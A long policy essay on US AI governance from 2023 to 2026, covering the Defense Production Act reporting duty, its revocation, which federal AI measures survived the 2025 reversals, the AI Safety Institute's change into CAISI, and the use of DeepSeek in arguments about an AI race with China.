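The main argument for the order was that, without the reports, the government would often learn what a new model could do only when everyone else did. BIS called the information vital for ensuring that models are reliable, can withstand cyberattacks and are hard for adversaries to misuse. The reports could give officials some warning, though they couldn't ensure any of this by themselves.

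Republicans objected to the legal basis within weeks. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) described a hearing at which Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent because he had invoked it for AI reports but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production. In February 2024, twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Secretary to dispute the department's authority. Nancy Mace, chairing a House hearing the next month, called this use of the act "quite frankly, illegal", according to the transcript.

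At that hearing, Chilson (2024), a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* that the act exists to get goods produced for national defence. Presidents typically use it to give government contracts priority, and sometimes to pay for extra capacity. The order instead demanded confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract. Chilson added that lawmaking belongs to Congress, which had 78 AI bills before it. Chilson also objected that the act is for emergencies, while the order named no emergency and set no end date. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, likewise objected that the act is meant for securing supplies, not testing products.

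Commerce cited section 705 of the act as its authority. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and explicitly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that defence manufacturers would come to depend on these models, so the government needed to know who was building them, how reliable and secure they were, and what an adversary might do with them.

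The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* called the public objections "legally dubious". That seems right for the objection about production, because Section 705 is a power to collect information and the powers to direct production are in other parts of the act. The emergency objection is also weaker than it sounds, because Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of national defence. But the memo found the "ongoing" duty unusual. Earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single point in time, and BIS had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had objected even to collecting such data in peacetime.

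The quarterly rule was the part meant to last, but it was probably more exposed to a lawsuit than the January survey. Nobody had sued when the memo appeared, and the revocation removed the reason to sue.

Some objections were about policy. Chilson pointed out that the order's general definition of AI could include financial software from the 1980s, and that voluntary guidance can become obligatory once regulators or courts treat it as the standard of care. The worry about guidance is reasonable, but the reporting duty did not depend on the broad definition. BIS expected the new rule to require a total of 5,000 hours of work a year across all companies. Spread over 15 companies, that is about two months of one person's work at each. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to compute thresholds, whose weaknesses even their supporters admit.

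Chilson had also warned that the order would create a precedent for presidents to regulate the economy alone, a concern that remained relevant after the order was revoked. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, apparently under its much stronger power to compel companies to accept contracts. Strategists who had welcomed the order's use of the act in 2023 had little control over who would use it next. According to an article in Lawfare, Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all. Another 2026 Lawfare article argued that using the act's information powers to govern frontier models goes against the marginal role Congress intended for them.

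### The revocation

Trump had promised during the campaign to rescind the order. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, linked the decision to the Republican platform, which called for speeding up AI research and deployment. After Trump won the election on 5 November 2024, companies had good reason to expect the reporting duty to end within eleven weeks.

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked Biden's order in a single line of a long list (Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* gives the total as 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The opening section of Order 14148 justifies the revocations on grounds of diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and does not mention AI. The order also directed two White House councils to review everything agencies had done under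 the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate.

Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The president's science adviser, national security adviser and special adviser for AI and crypto had to identify any action under Order 14110 that might obstruct this policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and White House staff had 180 days to write an action plan.

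After Trump revoked the order, undoing its results still required a review with several deadlines, and some results could not be undone. Agencies had already published their reports, and officials had read what companies sent them. By the White House's count, the government had also hired more than 250 AI specialists. Some bodies created alongside the order outlasted it, including the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed. Biden's January 2025 order on data centres and their energy supply also survived the first round of rescissions, which Frazier thought might reflect Trump's wish to see the AI sector grow. Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 in his own order on data-centre permits.

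### What a final rule or a statute would have kept

If Commerce had finished the reporting rule before the inauguration, the rule could plausibly have stayed in force after the revocation of Order 14110 until Commerce formally repealed it. The proposal also cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order delegating the Act's powers, so the revocation would have removed only one of its three sources of authority.

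The history of a different rule gives some evidence about whether it would have gone on working. On 15 January 2025 Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, of the weights of models above a compute threshold. On 13 May Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. GAO later decided that the press release was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported that BIS sent a final rule rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The Diffusion Rule was therefore still formally in place fourteen months after publication, although Commerce had stopped enforcing it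 after four months.

The reporting rule would have been even easier to neglect. Companies would have sent BIS a short notice each quarter, but the useful information was to come from their answers to BIS's follow-up questions. If BIS had asked none, it would have received only the notices. On the other hand, the rule affected far fewer companies than the export controls did and cost them little, so the new administration would have had less reason to bother with it.

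The order's provisions differ in how much a final rule could have protected them:

| Provision | With a final rule in January 2025 | With a statute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly reports on training runs and clusters | Remains until Commerce completes a repeal, but Commerce can stop asking questions | The president can't repeal the duty, though an agency can still enforce it weakly |
| Reports on biological models above 10^23 operations | Lapses, because the proposed rule left these models out | Remains if Congress includes them |
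| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Remains while the president keeps the underlying national emergency in force | Remains without any emergency |
| Guidelines, testing tools and other agency tasks | Mostly unprotected, because these were instructions within the government | Congress can make the tasks mandatory and pay for them |
| Licences, or a power to stop a release | Was never part of the order | Possible only here, for a full licensing system |

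In its memo, the Institute for Law & AI reviewed eleven groups of existing powers and concluded that, without new legislation, they could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models. Even a reporting rule would have eventually depended on Congress, because the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. The last extension Lawfare mentioned ran through September 2026.

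This doesn't make the order a bad bet for the people who worked on it. In a hypothetical example, an order that is certain to be signed, with fifteen months until a possible change of president and an even chance of surviving another four years, has an expected life of three and a quarter years. A bill with a 10 percent chance of passing, and ten years of life if it does, has an expected life of one year. The order also takes much less work. But the years aren't equally valuable. Hardly any model crossed the threshold during the first fifteen months, so most of the benefit depended on the election. An order of June 2026 revived early government access to models, on voluntary terms, but by then the reporting duty had been gone for well over a year.

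An earlier rule would probably have been the easiest improvement. Commerce took more than ten months to propose one. Even if it had finished in the last weeks of Biden's term, the new Congress could have cancelled the rule by simple majorities under the Congressional Review Act, which gives Congress a limited time to reject new regulations. To avoid that risk, Commerce would have had to start drafting almost as soon as Biden signed the order and finish by about the summer of 2024. Lending BIS a few lawyers and engineers in the winter of 2023–24 might have done more for the reporting duty than any campaigning after the election.

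## Which US measures survived the 2025 reversals

The revocation of Order 14110 ended the reporting duty, but many other Biden-era federal AI measures did not depend on that order alone, so President Trump's officials had to deal with them one at a time. The administration kept many of Biden's AI policies, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credited Trump with having "eliminated" them immediately on returning to office.

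A measure is durable if it keeps its function, so this section classifies measures by what officials still do. A measure is kept if officials still carry it out for roughly its original purpose. It is kept in a new form if a renamed office or replacement text serves most of the same functions under a different mandate. It is suspended if it remains on paper but nobody carries it out, and abolished if it ended without a successor.

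### Patashnik on why reforms last

The political scientist Eric Patashnik followed six American reforms, in areas such as taxes, farm subsidies and airlines, for years after they passed. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, writes that they were meant to benefit the general public, had no powerful interest groups behind them and often went against the incentives of elected officials. Measures against AI catastrophe fit that description fairly well.

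Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* argues that the reforms that last destroy an existing policy subsystem (the settled circle of agencies, committees and interest groups that runs a policy area) and change the politics around it. Airline deregulation did this. Congress closed the board that had set fares and routes, and airlines then spent heavily on new networks. Restoring the old system would have meant rebuilding the agency and fighting the companies that had adapted. The 1986 tax reform, by contrast, removed many tax breaks but left in place the committees that grant them, and Congress gradually added new ones.

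A reform can also create its own defenders. Galvin (2020) describes how a policy may lead people to invest in it and turn former opponents into supporters. The usual example is Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. President Johnson expected its beneficiaries to protect it, and they did. But loyal beneficiaries don't guarantee that a programme will grow. Patashnik and Zelizer point out that Medicare did not lead to coverage for other groups, although some of its sponsors had hoped it would.

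Most of the AI measures were between a few days and two years old when Trump took office, which left little time for anyone to benefit from them or adapt to them. If Patashnik is right, the measures that survived should mostly be ones that already had beneficiaries or that some organisation had already spent money adapting to.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre stayed inside NIST and would still test models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*).

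The new mandate largely covers two of the three dangerous capabilities in Order 14110, weapons of mass destruction and automated hacking. It doesn't name the third, evading human control through deception, although its list of risks is introduced by "such as" and so could include it. The statement mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems. Lutnick also gave the centre work that has little to do with safety, such as assessing the state of international competition and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

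The government's testing agreements with AI companies survived. The US AI Safety Institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and its successor, CAISI, renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The institute's taskforce on national security testing also grew, from experts at six departments and agencies in late 2024 to more than ten agencies in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

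Funding hardly changed for the federal office that is supposed to test the world's most capable AI models. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the office's 2026 appropriation as up to $10 million, the same ceiling as in 2024 and very little for that task.

### The other measures

In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to assess the impact of AI that could affect people's rights or safety, test it in realistic conditions, monitor it, and look for discrimination. The office replaced this guidance in April 2025 with a version that merges the two categories into "high-impact AI". The new version keeps the impact assessments, testing, monitoring, human oversight and a route for appeals, as well as each agency's chief AI officer and the public lists of AI uses. It drops the separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination,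 and the right in some cases to opt out in favour of a human. Congress had required some form of guidance by statute in 2020, so the budget office couldn't drop it entirely.

The export controls on advanced chips survived in a weaker form. The Commerce Department issued the main rules in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and tightened them in 2023 and 2024. Companies still need a licence to export the chips the rules cover, but the Trump administration has loosened the controls in places. It stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in December agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue.

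The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended these controls to most of the world. It divided countries into three groups: close allies with few limits, a large middle group with caps on chip imports, and adversaries that could import almost none. Commerce dropped enforcement two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule. Few companies had yet invested in the rule, in Patashnik's sense of reorganising their business around it, and Nvidia had attacked it from the start. It counts as suspended because Commerce never completed a formal repeal.

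Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and listed uses they had to avoid. It also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for companies that volunteered models for testing. Trump left the memorandum off his January 2025 list of rescissions and did not publicly revoke it later that year. Part of it is classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of it agencies still follow. The role of main contact clearly survived almost unchanged, since Lutnick's statement made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact".

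The National AI Research Resource began in January 2024 as a pilot that gives academics access to computing power, data and models. Universities across the country are its natural supporters, and it imposes no costs on companies. In June 2026 the House science committee voted 29–0 for a bill to put it into law. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the foundation, which runs the pilot, had opened a new centre to widen researchers' access to computing.

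Gene-synthesis screening fared worse, although few people openly oppose it. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen, and under a 2024 White House framework, federally funded researchers would have had to buy only from companies that did so. In May 2025, days after that requirement was due to take full effect, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The administration said it wanted stronger screening, but the deadline passed in August without a new version. None had appeared by the end of the year, and in practice there was less screening.

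At the White House in July 2023, seven companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights. They said the promises would remain in effect until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody cancelled the promises in 2025, but the new administration made no visible attempt to hold the companies to them.

Trump obtained a new set of promises from AI companies on 29 September 2026. The terms include internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both the 2023 promises and the new accord, as did Nvidia, which had joined the earlier promises in a second round in September 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection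 signed only in 2023, and xAI only in 2026. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation. The new text deals more with how companies govern themselves than with particular tests, and it came after a gap of more than a year and a half, so it looks like a fresh start, and the 2023 promises count as suspended.

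### What the AI Action Plan carried over

The administration published its own programme, America's AI Action Plan, in July 2025. *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) describes the plan as nearly a hundred federal actions. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes the plan's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

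America's AI Action Plan called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It also proposed a lasting operation for the research computing pilot, tighter enforcement of chip controls, and a council of agencies' chief AI officers. On gene synthesis, it went further than the Biden administration's 2024 framework, calling for enforcement where the framework had relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. The plan also called for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control, both standard topics in technical alignment research.

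The 2025 reversals consistently narrowed federal oversight of AI. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risk. Neither the licensing ideas of 2023 nor the reporting duty returned.

The plan is good evidence of what the administration was willing to endorse, but not of what it would do. The administration missed the gene-synthesis deadline less than two weeks after the plan called for stricter screening.

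### Does legal form or purpose predict survival?

The table also includes the reporting duty and Biden's January 2025 order on data centres, both from the previous section. Trump revoked the data-centre order too. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* reported that his replacement order still directed agencies to open federal land to data centres but dropped the climate and diversity conditions. The entries for the budget office guidance, the national security memorandum and gene synthesis cover events up to the end of 2025.

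| Measure | Legal form | Main purpose | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting duty for large training runs | Presidential order | Safety | Abolished |
| National security memorandum | Presidential order | Security | Kept |
| Data centres on federal land | Presidential order | Competitiveness | Kept in a new form |
| Budget office guidance | White House guidance | Rights | Kept in a new form |
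| Gene-synthesis screening | White House guidance | Security | Suspended |
| Chip export controls | Agency rule | Security | Kept |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | Security | Suspended |
| AI Safety Institute | Agency office or programme | Safety | Kept in a new form |
| Research computing pilot | Agency office or programme | Competitiveness | Kept |
| 2023 company commitments | Company promise | Safety | Suspended |

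Six of the ten survived, if a new form counts as survival. Someone who guessed "survived" every time would therefore be right six times.

A guesser who knows each measure's legal form, and always picks the more common outcome for that form, is right about seven of the ten. Two of the three presidential orders and both agency programmes survived, which gives four correct guesses. Guidance and agency rules each split one to one, which adds two, and the company promises did not survive, which adds one. Knowing each measure's purpose instead also gives seven (two for security, two for competitiveness, one for rights and two for safety), so neither is much better than knowing nothing.

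A measure's purpose is somewhat better at predicting whether it survived *unchanged*. The three measures that did were all about security or competitiveness, and no rights or safety measure survived without a new mandate. But six of the ten measures were about security or competitiveness, so three picked at random would all come from that group one time in six.

The cases divide better by whether a measure placed demands on organisations outside the government. Five did (the reporting duty, gene-synthesis screening, the chip controls, the Diffusion Rule and the company promises), and only the chip controls survived. The other five measures all survived. This rule gets nine out of ten right, or eight if the promises belong in the other group because companies joined by choice. It was drawn from the results, so it deserves less trust than a prediction made in advance. It does fit the data-centre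 order, where the offer of land survived and the conditions on developers didn't.

Ten cases is a small sample, and they aren't independent, because one administration decided nearly all of them within a year. Classifying the measures also involves judgement. For example, the reporting duty could as easily count as a security measure, and a stricter reader might classify the chip controls as half-abandoned.

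If the pattern is real, it is awkward for AI risk strategists. Measures that constrain nobody are easy to keep, but many governance proposals are supposed to reduce risk by constraining developers. Many strategists compare measures by expected value, and the measures most likely to survive would then tend to have small effects, so choosing the most durable ones won't necessarily reduce risk much. The surviving offices are still useful to people who do technical work. A centre with five testing agreements and $10 million a year needs better tests, and it can use them whichever party is in power.

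### Is CAISI still a safety institute?

The result depends most on how the AI Safety Institute is classified. If it is counted as not surviving, then every safety measure failed, so a measure's purpose predicts survival correctly in eight cases out of ten and its legal form in only six.

Observers disagreed about the renamed institute from the first week. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Carvao also noticed a contradiction in Lutnick's statement, which promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators.

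The testing record up to May 2026 supports MacKenzie. The centre was working with more companies and partner agencies, and it had access to unreleased models. Its staff were still testing models a year after the institute lost the word "safety" from its name, so those who took that change as the end of the institute were wrong.

The more serious damage came afterwards and had little to do with the name. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in November, recounts that the government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the head of NIST would fill in. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed. Its budget was about an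 eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered the government to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, but their account fits Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report that three senior officials would move there because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, and both could easily be right.

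The original institute told the government what new models could do and gave everyone else some independent evidence. As far as outsiders can tell, CAISI still informs the government, so "kept in a new form" seems the right code, but it has mostly stopped giving evidence to anyone else. This is a problem for strategists worried about loss of control, because the 2025 mandate neither requires nor forbids tests for deception, and without published reports they can't find out whether anyone is running them.

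The centre has gained the kind of defenders that Patashnik's theory predicts. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it until the bill was closer to a full House vote.

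Companies like OpenAI gain from having one competent federal tester, but much less from the publication of unflattering results. Their support may well keep the centre open without protecting its independence, so a strategist with some influence over the bill should probably push for a duty to publish and protection for the director, and leave the centre's name to Congress.

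## DeepSeek and the race with China as a policy argument

The export controls on advanced chips were the only federal measures imposing requirements on companies that lasted through 2025. Politicians could defend the controls as a way to slow China in a race with America, and opponents of safety rules could appeal to the same race by saying the rules would hold America back. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek gave people who argued from this race a vivid example.

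### What race framing assumes

Race framing presents AI policy chiefly as a contest with a rival state, so that restraint looks like losing. This goes further than recognizing that American and Chinese companies compete to build better AI models and that both governments want their own companies to do well. A person can accept those facts and still want strict safety rules for AI companies, like the crash-test standards that competing carmakers obey.

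People who call AI competition an "arms race" often don't argue for the term. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, cites a memorandum that the US defense secretary signed in January 2026. A sentence in it about system architecture opens with "In the AI arms race", as if everyone already agreed that there was one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend to agree that "arms race" is the wrong term for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though military uses of AI could produce an arms race.

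As an argument against safety rules, the framing needs four premises:

- America's lead over China is small.
- Whoever leads when AI becomes very powerful will gain a lasting advantage.
- Rules would slow the leader by enough to matter.
- China will not restrain itself in return.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in detail that the outcome depends on which country leads in AI. He reasoned that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can eventually help build smarter ones. If the United States and China were level, he added, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses and then pull ahead. He presented both steps as possibilities, and nobody has evidence that would settle either.

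Whether a rule slows the leader enough to matter depends on the size of the lead and the delay the rule causes. If the lead is eight months, a six-month pause that bound only American companies would use up three quarters of it. The reporting duty in Order 14110 would have caused far less delay, because it would have taken companies very little work. A person could accept all four premises and still have no good objection to a rule that light.

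The argument also leaves out loss of control, a major worry for some strategists. A country benefits from reaching very powerful AI first only if it can control what it has built. If it can't yet, a lead is useful mainly because the country can give up some of it to work on safety, which is a reason to want rules as well as a lead.

### What happened in January 2025

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Its results were similar to those of OpenAI's o1, and anyone could download its weights. A week after R1's release, DeepSeek's chatbot was the top free app in Apple's American store. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, which cut the chipmaker's market value by almost $600 billion. No American company had ever lost so much market value in a day, according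 to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*.

Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure for V3, reported by Quartz, which people compared with the billions that American companies were spending. But the figure covered a single training run. It excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek had acknowledged in its technical report, and the chips that the company already owned. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion. The figure also excluded the later training that turned V3 into R1, although Amodei thinks that step was cheap.

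Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what anyone should have expected. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year, and he judged V3 to be worse than the best American models by about a factor of two in training cost. By those estimates, a model like V3 would normally cost an eighth as much as an American model from a year earlier. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an eighth of, say, $40 million is $5 million. Some of Amodei's inputs are guesses, and he had an interest in this conclusion because he runs a competitor and was already campaigning for chip controls. But his point that people were comparing one training run with whole company budgets doesn't depend on the guesses. The new development, in his view, was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings.

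President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" that evening and told American companies to be "laser-focused on competing to win", though he also called cheaper AI "a positive". In the same speech, The Daily Wire reported, he said he had revoked Biden's AI rules "so that AI companies can once again focus on being the best". He had promised to revoke them during the campaign and did so a week before Nvidia's shares fell, so DeepSeek can't have been the reason, but it gave him a better justification for the policy.

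Members of Congress also tended to find support in R1 for what they already wanted. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said the announcement was "precisely why I made AI a top priority" and hoped it would revive bipartisan work on AI, according to the Congressional Record. Jay Obernolte, the House Republican who later sponsored the research computing bill, said that "companies need clarity as soon as possible" (Mintz, 2025). Democratic senator Mark Warner was among those less sure what had happened. He asked whether the model was as powerful as DeepSeek claimed, but he also wanted to keep the best American models out of China's hands, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025).

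Sam Altman called R1 "an impressive model". According to FGS Global (2025), a consultancy, he and two Republican senators also worried that DeepSeek had distilled American technology by training its model on the outputs of American ones. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said there was evidence that DeepSeek had learned from OpenAI's models. If so, part of China's progress depended on American progress, and speeding up American AI would also speed up China's.

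### From speeches to policy texts

In early 2025 the White House asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan. In its March submission, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for relief from state AI laws and freedom to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic, in a submission sent a week earlier, also argued from competition with China. It asked for tighter chip controls, better security at AI labs and government testing of models for national security risks.

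Vice President JD Vance argued against heavy regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025. Republican senator Ted Cruz made a similar case when announcing a May hearing entitled "Winning the AI Race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes his statement that America should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". At the hearing, Altman testified that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous", though he had suggested licences to another Senate panel two years earlier. DeepSeek may have contributed to his change of position, but by then OpenAI also had a much larger business to protect and a different party was in power.

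*Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls this pattern a "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that officials and companies use the race to limit regulation at home and to reduce international efforts to statements of principle. Speeches like Cruz's are good evidence that politicians make the argument, but weaker evidence that it changes their votes, because a senator who dislikes regulation for other reasons will also find it convenient to mention China.

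It is also hard to tell from quotations whether the framing is spreading. In 2020 Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an analysis of more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell, which someone who only collected examples would have missed. The study is too old to measure the effect of DeepSeek, but the same caution applies to the many race speeches of 2025, when politicians were talking more about AI in general.

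### Why the argument also supports restrictions

Framing AI as a race favours any measure that hurts China more than America, most obviously chip controls. Ten days after R1's release, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House committee on competition with China asked the national security adviser to consider controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on, and to tighten checks on shipments through third countries (House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025)). Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI development from China's. Other members proposed banning DeepSeek from government devices and requiring exported chips to be able to report their location.

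The race with China also strengthens the case for security at AI labs. A rival that steals a model's weights erases the lead at once, without needing the chips or researchers that produced the model. China hawks therefore want to prevent such theft, as do strategists who fear catastrophic misuse.

People disagreed after DeepSeek's success about whether the chip controls were working. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* took R1 as a sign of how quickly China could innovate around them. Amodei replied that DeepSeek's reported stock included chips that Nvidia had probably shipped before the United States banned them in October 2023, and others that were still legal. He thought some had probably been smuggled, but that smugglers could not move the millions of chips that future models would need. Amodei has the better argument about what R1 proved, since a model trained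 largely on chips that were legal to buy is weak evidence about whether a ban works. His claim that well-enforced controls are "the only thing" that can keep China from getting millions of chips goes much further, and R1 doesn't support it either.

The Biden administration had also thought in terms of a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters whose private conversations with Biden's senior officials always "came back to China". Those officials nevertheless created the reporting duty and the AI Safety Institute, so belief in a race can't by itself explain the 2025 reversals. The Republican platform's opposition to Biden's order may be part of the explanation.

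Strategists who win support for chip controls by arguing that America must have better models than China strengthen a premise that others will use against safety rules. They could instead use Barnett's argument that governments need to track chips to keep the option of restraining AI. That argument supports the controls whether the goal is a mutual halt or an American lead, but it is probably less persuasive to a member of Congress who mainly wants to beat China.

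### Is China racing?

A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the race for global dominance largely "a fiction". The critic argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. Many of the people who tell it would profit from looser rules or more investment. On this view, there is a race to build AI that matches people across most tasks, but it is mostly between American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story becomes widely accepted.

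China also regulates its own companies. Since 2023, those offering generative AI to the public have had to follow national rules, including security assessments for many services. This counts against the idea that regulation would burden only America. It is weaker evidence of restraint about catastrophic risk, because the rules mostly cover political content.

People who believe China is racing point to the actions of Chinese companies and banks. CSIS noted that three other Chinese labs announced strong models at about the same time as DeepSeek, and thought the government had probably coordinated the announcements. The Bank of China promised a trillion yuan of support for the AI industry that same month. Thierer (2025), in testimony to a House committee, called R1 an "AI Sputnik moment" and stressed how quickly Alibaba had followed with a model that it said was better. Amodei's argument doesn't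 depend on China racing. He described DeepSeek's staff as curious researchers who want to make useful technology, but said they answer to an authoritarian government that could use whatever they build.

Many supporters of the race story have something to gain from it, as critics say, but this doesn't make the story false. The critics' evidence about China's aims is also of limited use, because aims can change within a few years and outsiders can't observe them well. On the other side, China's heavy investment shows that it wants a strong AI industry, as many countries do, but it doesn't show that China would reject limits that also applied to America. The most direct way to find out whether it would accept such limits is to negotiate, which the two governments began to do in 2026.

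### The gap, the chips and the talks in late 2026

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of four to fourteen months. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and still some months behind the leading American models. The premise that America's lead is small has therefore held up well. These comparisons cover only released models, so they probably understate the American lead. They also provide no evidence that revoking Order 14110 widened it. That isn't surprising if the order had burdened companies so little, and the Trump administration's decision to let China buy better chips may have narrowed the lead.

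The administration closed one large gap in the chip controls in November 2026. Existing rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. It also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

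Order 14110 had sought only reports from cloud companies about their foreign customers, so the Trump administration went further on this point than the order it had revoked. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), but credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. Commerce had faced criticism over its handling of chip exports, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had voiced disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on the subject.

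The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year. They had discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, which Stan (2026) wrote before the second meeting.

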